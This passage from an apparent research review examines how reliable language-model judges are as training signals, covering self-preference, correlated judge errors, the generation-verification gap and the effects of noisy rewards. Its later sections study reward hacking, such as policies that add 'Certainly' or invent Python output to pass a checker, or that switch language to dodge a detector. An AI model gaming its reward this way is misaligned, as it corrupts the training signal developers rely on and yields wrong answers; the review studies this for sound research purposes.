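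The remainder varied between models. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B was still 20 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer when that answer was its own, though this figure comes from only 20 questions. Several smaller models showed no excess.

Tests of self-preference in newer models also need controls. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored its own outputs 0.86 points higher than those of other models, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher. Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences.

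When a judge rewards a wrong answer, the effect on the policy is the same whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the reason. If the judge favours its own writing, a developer can use a different judge of similar ability. But if the judge failed to detect the error, the replacement may well make the same mistake.

### Are stronger judges fairer?

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 20 models favored their own answers to 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored all the answers out of ten. The researchers then paired each model's answers with other models' answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points, and asked the model to choose between them in both orders. They counted how often it chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when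 other models had written the pair.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. This difference of 31 percentage points was the highest self-preference of any model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at minus 23 points, which means it favoured other models' answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three were close to neutral.

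The quality of a model's answers had no clear relationship with how much it favoured its own. Of the thirteen models that could pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves substantially, four favoured others and three were roughly neutral. Self-preference also differed sharply between two versions of the same model line, at 2 points for DeepSeek-V3-0324 and 23 for the later DeepSeek-V3.2.

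The main weakness of this study is its definition of equal quality. Scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by more than 0.25 points for over half of the answers, so many "equal" pairs may not have been equal, and models may sometimes have preferred their own answers because they were better. Some strong models also did surprisingly badly. Kimi-K2-Thinking picked the better of two clearly unequal answers only 51% of the time, perhaps because the prompt required a one-letter reply. Yang and colleagues give good evidence that a capable model isn't necessarily a fair judge, but their figures for individual models are less certain.

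### Why familiar text might seem better

One proposed cause of a judge model's preference for its own answers is familiarity. A model usually assigns high probability to its own answers because it generates text by sampling likely words. If it also tends to rate more probable text as better, its own answers will have an advantage even when it doesn't recognise them.

If this explanation is right, hiding who wrote each answer should make little difference, and judges should also favour answers from similar models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found both in a test on medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of other judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the effect slightly, by about 8%. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own.

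However, a difference in standards would produce the same pattern. A model that values caution will write cautious answers and rate them highly, and related models probably will too. An earlier study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), instead linked self-preference to recognition, because models better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has shown how much each contributes.

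### Mistakes that judges share

Requiring several judges to agree filters out more wrong answers than using one, but only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose that three judges each accept 30% of wrong answers, and that a developer rewards an answer only when all three accept it. Together they will accept 2.7% of wrong answers (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if their mistakes are independent, and 30% if they always make the same mistakes. Developers train models on similar data, so the actual rate should fall between these two figures.

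Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven companies. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar\phi$, it is

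$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

which gives 2.2 for the nine judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

With the same correlation, any two of the three invented judges would both accept about 17% of wrong answers (0.3² + 0.39 × 0.3 × 0.7) instead of 9%. The figure for all three depends on how their mistakes overlap, but under a common statistical model (the beta-binomial), it would be about 12%, more than four times the figure for independent judges.

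Some of the answers Kohli counted as errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the judges still made similar errors on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, and the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes there. They also made similar errors on a separate set of comparisons with definite answers. Choosing judges from different companies helped very little, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more similar.

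Larger studies have found the same pattern in how models answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

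A judge model that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason. They also underestimated stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much two models' answers, including their mistakes, overlapped beyond what their accuracy would predict. Nine judge models then marked answers from many models without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%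 correct against 41%). Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues note that they found a correlation but didn't show that similarity causes the higher marks. Their models are also old, but there is newer evidence that the problem persists. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes, and using more expensive language models didn't help. The results don't show whether the judges had learned the same habits or the human graders were following unwritten conventions.

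### Agreement with people

The usual defence of judge models is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues reported this for GPT-4 in 2023. There is good evidence for it in 2026 too, mainly on tasks where someone has broken quality down into specific questions.

*SLR-Eval* (2026) used judges to check whether software specifications met individual criteria. A single judgement agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, about as often as the two reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%). *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used judges to check whether a reply broke a particular rule. They agreed with people 86.7% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges with the combined verdict of five experts. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77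 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts.

Judge models agree less with people when the criterion is broader or more subjective. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. The judges reached 88% of the level of agreement between people on task quality, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective criteria. A review of medical studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found 89% agreement with experts on structured fact checks and 73% on the quality of mental-health counselling.

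The result closest to abstract reasoning comes from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), in which AI agents tried to explain how parts of a neural network work. Judge models agreed well with people on the agents' final outputs, with kappas of 0.75 and 0.86. Kappa fell to 0.48 on whether an agent had a sound plan for testing its explanation. People also agreed less with each other about the plans, so the lower kappa partly reflects how hard they are to judge.

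Judge models can sometimes match people on open-ended work. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge comparing research reports agreed with individual experts more often than the experts agreed with each other, and it agreed with the majority of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs. Ten pairs are too few to be conclusive.

Some reports make judges look better than people by comparing the judge with the experts' average score, but the experts only with each other. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average correlation between pairs of the 16 experts was only 0.158, while the judge's correlation with the experts' average score was 0.715. But averaging removes much of the experts' individual variation, so almost anyone would agree better with the average than with one expert. From these figures, we would expect a typical expert to have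 a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge still does better in this fairer comparison, but by much less. Correlation also doesn't measure how generous the scores are. On one of the qualities in that study, the judge's average score was 3.5 out of 5 and the experts' was 4.6, although they ranked the answers similarly.

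## Whether judging is easier than answering

A judge can make many mistakes and still be useful for training, as long as the answers it accepts are right more often than the policy's answers in general. The hope that a model can improve by judging itself rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Judging an answer is easier than producing one.
2. So a model can pick out the better of its own answers.
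3. Training on those answers makes the model better.
4. The improved model can repeat the process.

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take an enormous amount of computing, while checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. But even when a problem's answers are easy to check, a particular language model may not check them well.

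### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the second step a precise form. The *generation-verification gap* is the gain in average quality from keeping or up-weighting the answers that a judge prefers. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $s(x,y)$ be the judge's score for that answer. A function $w$ turns the score into a weight. If a developer simply discards low-scoring answers, for example, $w$ is 1 above the pass mark and 0 below it. The reweighted policy is

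$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, w(s(x,y))$$

and, writing $Q$ for the average true quality of a policy's answers,

$$\text{gap} = Q(\pi_w) - Q(\pi)$$

Suppose that a model is right 40% of the time, and that its judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones. So 57% of the accepted answers are right, and the gap is 17 percentage points. More generally, if the policy is right with probability $p$ and the judge accepts a share $a$ of all answers, then

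$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)J}{a}$$

where J is the judge's discrimination, here 0.40. Any judge with a positive J produces a positive gap, even if it is often wrong.

Now suppose training works perfectly, so the new model is right 57% of the time. Its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler, because training has reduced the ones the judge could spot. If the judge still accepts 80% of right answers but now accepts 70% of wrong ones, J falls to 0.10 and accuracy rises by about 3 points, to 60%. If the judge had continued to accept only 40% of wrong answers, accuracy would have reached 73%. The fourth step of the argument therefore depends on how well the judge detects the improved model's mistakes.

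The calculation assumes that the model sometimes gets each question right. If it always answered the same 40 questions correctly and always failed the other 60, choosing among its answers to each question would not raise its score.

A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a *relative* gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. If all the questions in the first round of the example were equally hard, the relative gap would be 29% (17 points out of a possible 60).

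The third step is less controversial. Song and colleagues note that a sufficiently flexible model can usually learn to reproduce the filtered answers closely, although errors in the reward can still distort what it learns. In their experiments, two models' accuracy rose by more than the gap after one round, but only because training had taught them the answer format that the grading program required.

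### Which models can pick out their better answers?

Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that had only completed pre-training. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. They compared several ways of judging, including the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a written justification followed by a score, and a knockout tournament between answers.

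On two sets of mathematics problems, small models such as Llama 2 7B generally had no gap, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with pre-training compute, at least when the model justified its score in writing. The absolute gap showed no such trend. These models are now very old, so the exact model size at which a gap appeared matters less than the pattern.

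The gap also depended on the task. On 3,610 trivia questions, it was below one percentage point for every Qwen 2 model, although the largest model answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so checking adds little.

A model may be unable to check answers even where checking is objectively easy. A program can check a sudoku solution far more easily than it can find one. Yet on 288 small sudokus, the answers that three of the four Qwen 2 models accepted were practically no more likely to be right than their answers overall. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, was right only 9% of the time, but 26% of the answers it accepted were right. The researchers suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of examples of checking mathematics in pre-training but few of checking sudokus.

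Newer models can be much better at recognising facts than at recalling them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed as they saw the fact more often. GPT 5.4 had a similar gap on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

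The two studies used different kinds of wrong answers, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the trivia result. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested models on false answers that the researchers supplied, while Song and colleagues tested models on the models' own mistakes. A model might easily reject an arbitrary basketball score but still accept a wrong score it generated itself. Self-training depends on catching the model's own mistakes, so a large gap between judging and answering on supplied errors may not help it much.

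Davidson and colleagues also found a case where judging lagged behind answering. After they retrained the open models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted both as correct.

### Better solvers are usually better judges

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without seeing the correct answers. Overall, the models that solved more problems were also better judges. On hard mathematics problems, however, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65% (a J of about 0.30), where guessing would give 50%. On hard questions that required reasoning in ordinary language, judges did worse than chance, and the better solvers were no better at judging than the others.

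Models often judge an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results, in which case judging is no easier than answering. When judges rejected a right answer to a hard problem, they had made a mistake in their own solution 39% of the time.

The same experiments support the idea that a better model's mistakes are harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers to mathematics problems, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B made fewer obvious slips, and its reasoning stayed consistent after the first mistake. This is only indirect evidence about repeated training, since the experiments compared different models, not successive versions of one model.

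*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether a model can recognise a correction that it couldn't have made. The researchers planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping a cause and its effect. Models then tried to improve the answers, either alone or with simulated user feedback that explained how to fix the error. The researchers picked out the cases where a small model, Qwen3-8B, had fixed the error only with feedback. This gave them pairs of revisions, only one of which still contained the error.

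Gemini 3 Flash then chose between the two revisions. It preferred the corrected one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the planted error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback. Some errors may be hard for any model to notice, so the result doesn't show that being unable to fix an error causes a model to misjudge it. The result also gives some support to the first step of the argument, because the judge usually recognised a correction it couldn't have made alone.

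The judge was much less accurate on its own revisions. When Gemini 3 Flash had fixed an error only with feedback, it preferred its corrected revision to its uncorrected one just 54.4% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, scored 54.6% on the same pairs. Both judges could declare a tie, which counted as a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also decided which revisions fixed the error, but it could see the feedback when it did so, and its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators.

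### Checking an argument

An argument in philosophy or strategy can't be checked the way a sudoku can, by confirming that each row contains every number. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied questions that have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. They argue that people can still judge individual arguments about these questions, and point out that philosophers on both sides of a debate often agree on which arguments are important. To test how well models judge arguments, they collected 951 critiques of short position texts and rated them by hand.

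One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that everything she believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 called this an excellent critique and gave it 0.9 out of 1, but three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05. The first premise is only a factual claim about what somebody believes. The second premise introduces the moral claim, because if everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. Another critique makes this point, and the experts gave it between 0.95 and 1.

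To see that the first critique fails, a judge has to work out where the moral claim really enters. Anyone who can do that could probably have written the better critique, so here judging seems to take about as much understanding as answering.

This was one of Opus 4's worst mistakes, and models did better overall. On a measure of how badly a model misordered the critiques, GPT-5 scored 0.080, while random ratings scored 0.173. Newer and larger models generally made fewer errors. Some of this success may be superficial, because most of the model-written critiques were weak and a judge could learn to recognise their style.

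Letting a model reason at length before judging made little difference. It reduced Opus 4's error from 0.099 to 0.094 and increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over well to conceptual questions. If they are right, progress on checkable tasks won't automatically produce good judges of abstract arguments.

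Judging some kinds of argument may even be harder than producing them. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models could debate well enough to change people's minds, but couldn't show that they understood the quality of the arguments or identify supporting premises. Wang, Li and colleagues warn in *Can LLMs Really Judge?* that models that answer correctly may still be unable to tell valid reasoning from plausible mistakes.

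### What happens when the process repeats

Song and colleagues also repeated the whole process with four Qwen 1.5 models on school-level mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and the largest (72 billion).

The answers also became less varied. The researchers measured this with *pass@k*, the share of questions a model gets right at least once in $k$ attempts. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. The model got more questions right within a few attempts, but it found fewer of the right answers it used to reach only occasionally. Song and colleagues suggest that it couldn't recognise these rare answers as right, so training made them even rarer. Once nearly all of a model's answers to a question are the same, the judge has little to choose between.

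Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, found similar diminishing returns with a newer model, Gemma 3 4B. They used logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who. The model judged each of its answers 16 times, and the researchers kept only those with reasonably consistent verdicts.

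| Training | Accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 78.0% |
| One self-judged round | 40.7% | 77.4% |
| Two self-judged rounds | 43.3% | 78.2% |
| Three self-judged rounds | 44.1% | 78.8% |

A single round with correct labels reached 46.6% accuracy, better than all three self-judged rounds. One self-judged round followed by a round with correct labels reached 53.2%. So the model could still learn a lot from these puzzles, but not from its own judgements alone.

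The judge didn't seem to get worse. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its J rose from 0.10 before training to 0.44 after one round. Yet the second round raised accuracy by just 2.6 points. The improved model's mistakes may have been harder to spot than those in the test, or something else, such as reusing the same puzzles in every round, may have limited the gains.

Training on a model's own judgements did worse than training on correct labels, with one clear exception. The larger Gemma 3 12B criticised and revised its answers, then trained on cases where it judged the original wrong and the revision right. It reached 52.8%, almost the same as the 53.6% it reached with correct labels. Some papers on methods that also train the judge claim as many as ten rounds of improvement.

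The gains were smaller with training questions that were harder to check. When Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on questions that included proofs and open-ended science questions, its accuracy rose by 1.6 points on one mathematics test and 2.9 on another. They suspect that the model couldn't tell correct solutions from plausible but wrong ones. But its accuracy on these tests was already above 75%, so it had less room to improve, and the training questions may also have been too different from the tests.

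### Does self-training add any new ability?

A model can improve by judging itself, even though it gets no outside information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as *sharpening*. On this view, the model already has knowledge that it doesn't reliably use when it answers. For example, it can easily calculate the probability it assigns to any given answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers may be impractical. Self-judgement picks out good answers that the model would otherwise give only occasionally, and training makes them more common.

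Huang and colleagues prove that sharpening a model by filtering its answers and training on the best ones works if the model already gives good answers enough probability, a condition called *coverage*. If a model produces a certain argument only once in a million attempts, a sample of a few hundred will almost certainly not include it, so the judge can't select it. In theory, reinforcement learning can get around this by deliberately exploring unusual answers.

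The logic-puzzle results fit this account, because accuracy rose while pass@32 barely moved. Training on checkable rewards can have a similar effect. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), it raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points, but the share of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) adopts the strongest version of this view, that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability the model didn't acquire in pre-training.

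Other results suggest that this claim is too strong. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pre-training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school-level mathematics. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information, and the agent did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the model can do before reinforcement learning starts. Qu trained three small models on artificial tasks that required combining simple skills. Some versions could carry out every skill separately but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution that training could reward. After modest training on examples of how to combine the skills, reinforcement learning led to large gains.

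The distinction also depends on how many attempts researchers allow. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. The model will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will usually fail a test that allows 64. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about 35% of the time. This would look like a new ability, even though the model could already do every step.

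A developer can estimate how much training could sharpen a model by first sampling many answers from it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, models with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher pass@k after it. But calculating pass@k requires knowing which attempts are right, which is hard to determine for abstract arguments.

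## Random and systematic errors in the training signal

Two judges that make the same number of mistakes can have opposite effects on training, because a policy can learn to exploit some mistakes but not others.

The chance of a *random error* depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers at random, the policy can't make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. A *systematic error* depends on features of the answer, such as its tone or format, so a policy can learn to cause or avoid the error. Both kinds of error include *false positives* (wrong answers accepted) and *false negatives* (right answers rejected).

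### Why J sets the direction of training

Rad and colleagues worked out what random errors do under GRPO, the method that reinforces answers scoring above their group's average. Suppose that a share $p$ of the policy's answers to a question are wrong, and write TPR and FPR for the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. A right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the average reward is

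$$q = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which for yes-or-no rewards is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Right answers therefore get an average advantage of $pJ/\sigma$, and wrong answers get $-(1-p)J/\sigma$. The gap between them is $J/\sigma$.

The hypothetical judge in the first section accepted 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, on questions where 80% of the answers were wrong. It therefore accepted 40% of all answers, so $\sigma$ is 0.49. The average advantage is +0.82 for a right answer and −0.20 for a wrong one, a gap of 1.02. With a perfect judge, the gap would be 2.5.

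The share of wrong answers then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and $J/\sigma$ is the gap just described. The factor $p(1-p)$ appears twice, for two reasons. First, GRPO learns by comparing right answers with wrong ones, so it learns most from questions the policy gets right about half the time. Second, the same change in the model's internal scores moves a probability of 50% much more than a probability of 1%. If the policy always or never gets a question right, the rate of change is zero.

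Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J determines what happens to the share of wrong answers. The share shrinks towards zero if J is positive, drifts by chance if J is zero, and grows towards 100% if J is negative. Rad and colleagues use the phrase "rate, not fate" to mean that random errors slow training but don't change where it ends, as long as J is positive.

This has two important exceptions in practice. First, many developers penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and at that point it generally gives more wrong answers if the judge has a lower J. Second, J can change as the policy changes, and the equation gives only the direction of training at a given moment.

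### Flipping the results of unit tests

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using about 10,000 Python problems with unit tests. They flipped the test results at random to produce chosen error rates, trained for 1,410 steps without a drift penalty, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

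| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |

Training changed direction where the equation predicts, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The experiment can't confirm that noisy training reaches the same final accuracy as clean training, because the noisier runs were still less accurate when the experiment ended.

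Of the two judges with a J of 0.3, the one that made only false positives did more damage than the one that made only false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to long-run convergence rates, but by their formulas the judge with only false positives should do better in the long run. The $\sigma$ term explains the result better. On hard questions, a judge that accepts no wrong answers accepts very few answers, so $\sigma$ is small and each accepted answer gets a large advantage. A judge that accepts 70% of wrong answers spreads its rewards over many answers, most of them wrong.

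At the model's starting accuracy, the equation predicts that learning is 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. This assumes very large groups. In a group of eight, the stricter judge will often reject every answer, and such a group gives no signal. Allowing for this reduces the ratio to about 1.25, if all the questions are equally hard. Once the policy is right more than half the time, false negatives slow learning more than false positives do.

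### How much random error training can tolerate

The strongest case that models can learn despite errors in the training signal comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of the groups, choosing again each time a problem came up. They then scored the model on 90 other problems, using the correct test results.

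Training with correct rewards raised the model's score from 0.49 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. With rewards reversed in up to 20% of groups, the score stayed within 0.01 of 0.89, and with 30% it was 0.02 lower. The loss at 20% could be somewhat larger, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018. With 40% reversed, the runs' best scores averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 with correct rewards.

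Reversing a group's rewards flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 30% of groups, the other 70% still push the policy in the right direction, leaving a net push of 40%, which matches a J of 0.4. At 50% the net push should be zero, yet the model still improved to about 0.60. The researchers had kept a small penalty for answers without a code block, so the model could still learn the format. Some of the improvement in the other runs may also have come from learning the format.

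Reversing whole groups did less harm than reversing individual answers. Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.89 when they reversed 10% of groups and 0.86 when they reversed 10% of individual answers, though they ran the individual version only twice. Reversing individual answers scrambles the ranking within a group, while reversing whole groups leaves each group's ranking either intact or inverted.

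Tolerance also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4. In another study, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study used a drift penalty, a fixed amount of training and no limit on how far the policy could move in one step, all of which may have made the errors more harmful.

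### Delay, plateau and collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied systematic errors on a task where the researchers could count every mistake. The policy had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program checked the result exactly, and the researchers added rules that made it wrongly accept or reject certain answers.

They describe four outcomes. Training is *ideal* when the checker makes almost no errors, and *delayed* when accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends up close to it. In a *plateau*, accuracy rises but levels off well below the ideal run. In a *collapse*, accuracy falls during training, sometimes almost to zero.

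| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
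| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. But a policy can't always avoid systematic false negatives. If a checker rejected every answer on some topic, the policy would learn nothing about that topic.

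The systematic false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted any answer within a set distance of the right one, the policy's answers soon fell within that distance nearly every time. They all earned the same reward, so training no longer favored more precise answers. The "Certainly" rule also led to a plateau. The policy began its answers with the word and usually still did the sum correctly. With the "python" rule, it wrote something resembling a Python program and then made up the program's output.

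The false-positive rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. In one test, the researchers halved the range of accepted errors so the checker accepted only overestimates, or only underestimates. This version produced fewer false positives at first but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the policy's answers in one direction.

The more informative measures were how often the rewarded feature appears before training and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average. The researchers tested 51 three-word phrases. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's initial answers, and those answers were worse than average. When the checker accepted every answer containing the phrase, the policy ended up repeating the instructions, and only 2% of its answers were right. Answers containing "let me verify" were about equally bad but less common (5.9%). Rewarding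 that phrase did almost no harm, because the policy learned to do the sums before it learned to use the phrase.

Both quantities depend on the policy as well as the checker. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the rule had no effect on it. Size alone didn't prevent the problem, since OLMo3-32B showed the same delay, plateau and collapse as the smaller models.

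Plateaus were easier to fix than collapses. Using the correct checker every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### How a good judge can become a bad one

The theory and the arithmetic experiments are compatible, because systematic errors can change J during training. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers. Of the policy's wrong answers, 80% are obvious mistakes, and the judge accepts 25% of them. The other 20% are plausible mistakes, and the judge accepts them all. The false-positive rate is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40, so J is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50.

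Suppose 40% of the answers are right at first, and each round of training makes the policy reproduce the mix of answers the judge accepted in the previous round. The last column shows what would happen if the judge instead accepted a random 40% of all wrong answers.

| Rounds | Right | Obvious mistakes | Plausible mistakes | J | Right, with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 48% | 12% | 0.50 | 40% |
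| 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.28 | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 6% | 25% | 0.05 | 77% |
| 3 | 70% | 2% | 29% | −0.06 | 88% |
| 5 | 66% | under 1% | 34% | −0.10 | 97% |
| 10 | 54% | under 1% | 46% | −0.10 | over 99% |
| 20 | 29% | under 1% | 71% | −0.10 | over 99% |

After one round, accuracy is exactly the same with both judges. With the judge that makes systematic errors, accuracy then peaks at 70% and falls, because the obvious mistakes are gone and the judge accepts the remaining mistakes more often than it accepts right answers.

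If the judge accepted 85% of plausible mistakes instead of all of them, J would fall to 0.05 but stay positive, so right answers would still eventually dominate, though very slowly. In this example, the initial J matters less than whether the policy can produce a kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts more often than right ones.

The example is too simple because a policy can produce a certain word more easily than a right answer. The arithmetic checker accepted every right answer, so answers containing "python" were accepted no more often than right ones. But the policy could write "python" every time, while at first only about a fifth of its sums were right. The competition is between ways of answering, so an easy trick can be accepted more often than a real attempt at the sum that often fails.

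This may also explain why the policy didn't exploit the "python" rule when Egashira and colleagues made it work only half the time, and why training was close to ideal. Doing the arithmetic probably soon brought more reward than exploiting the rule.

### Persistent errors that don't spread

A judge can make the same mistake every time without the policy learning to exploit it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied this with real unit tests. Zhang trained one version of a small coding model on 250 problems with about three original tests each, which let some wrong programs through, and another on the same problems with about 105 other tests each. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps.

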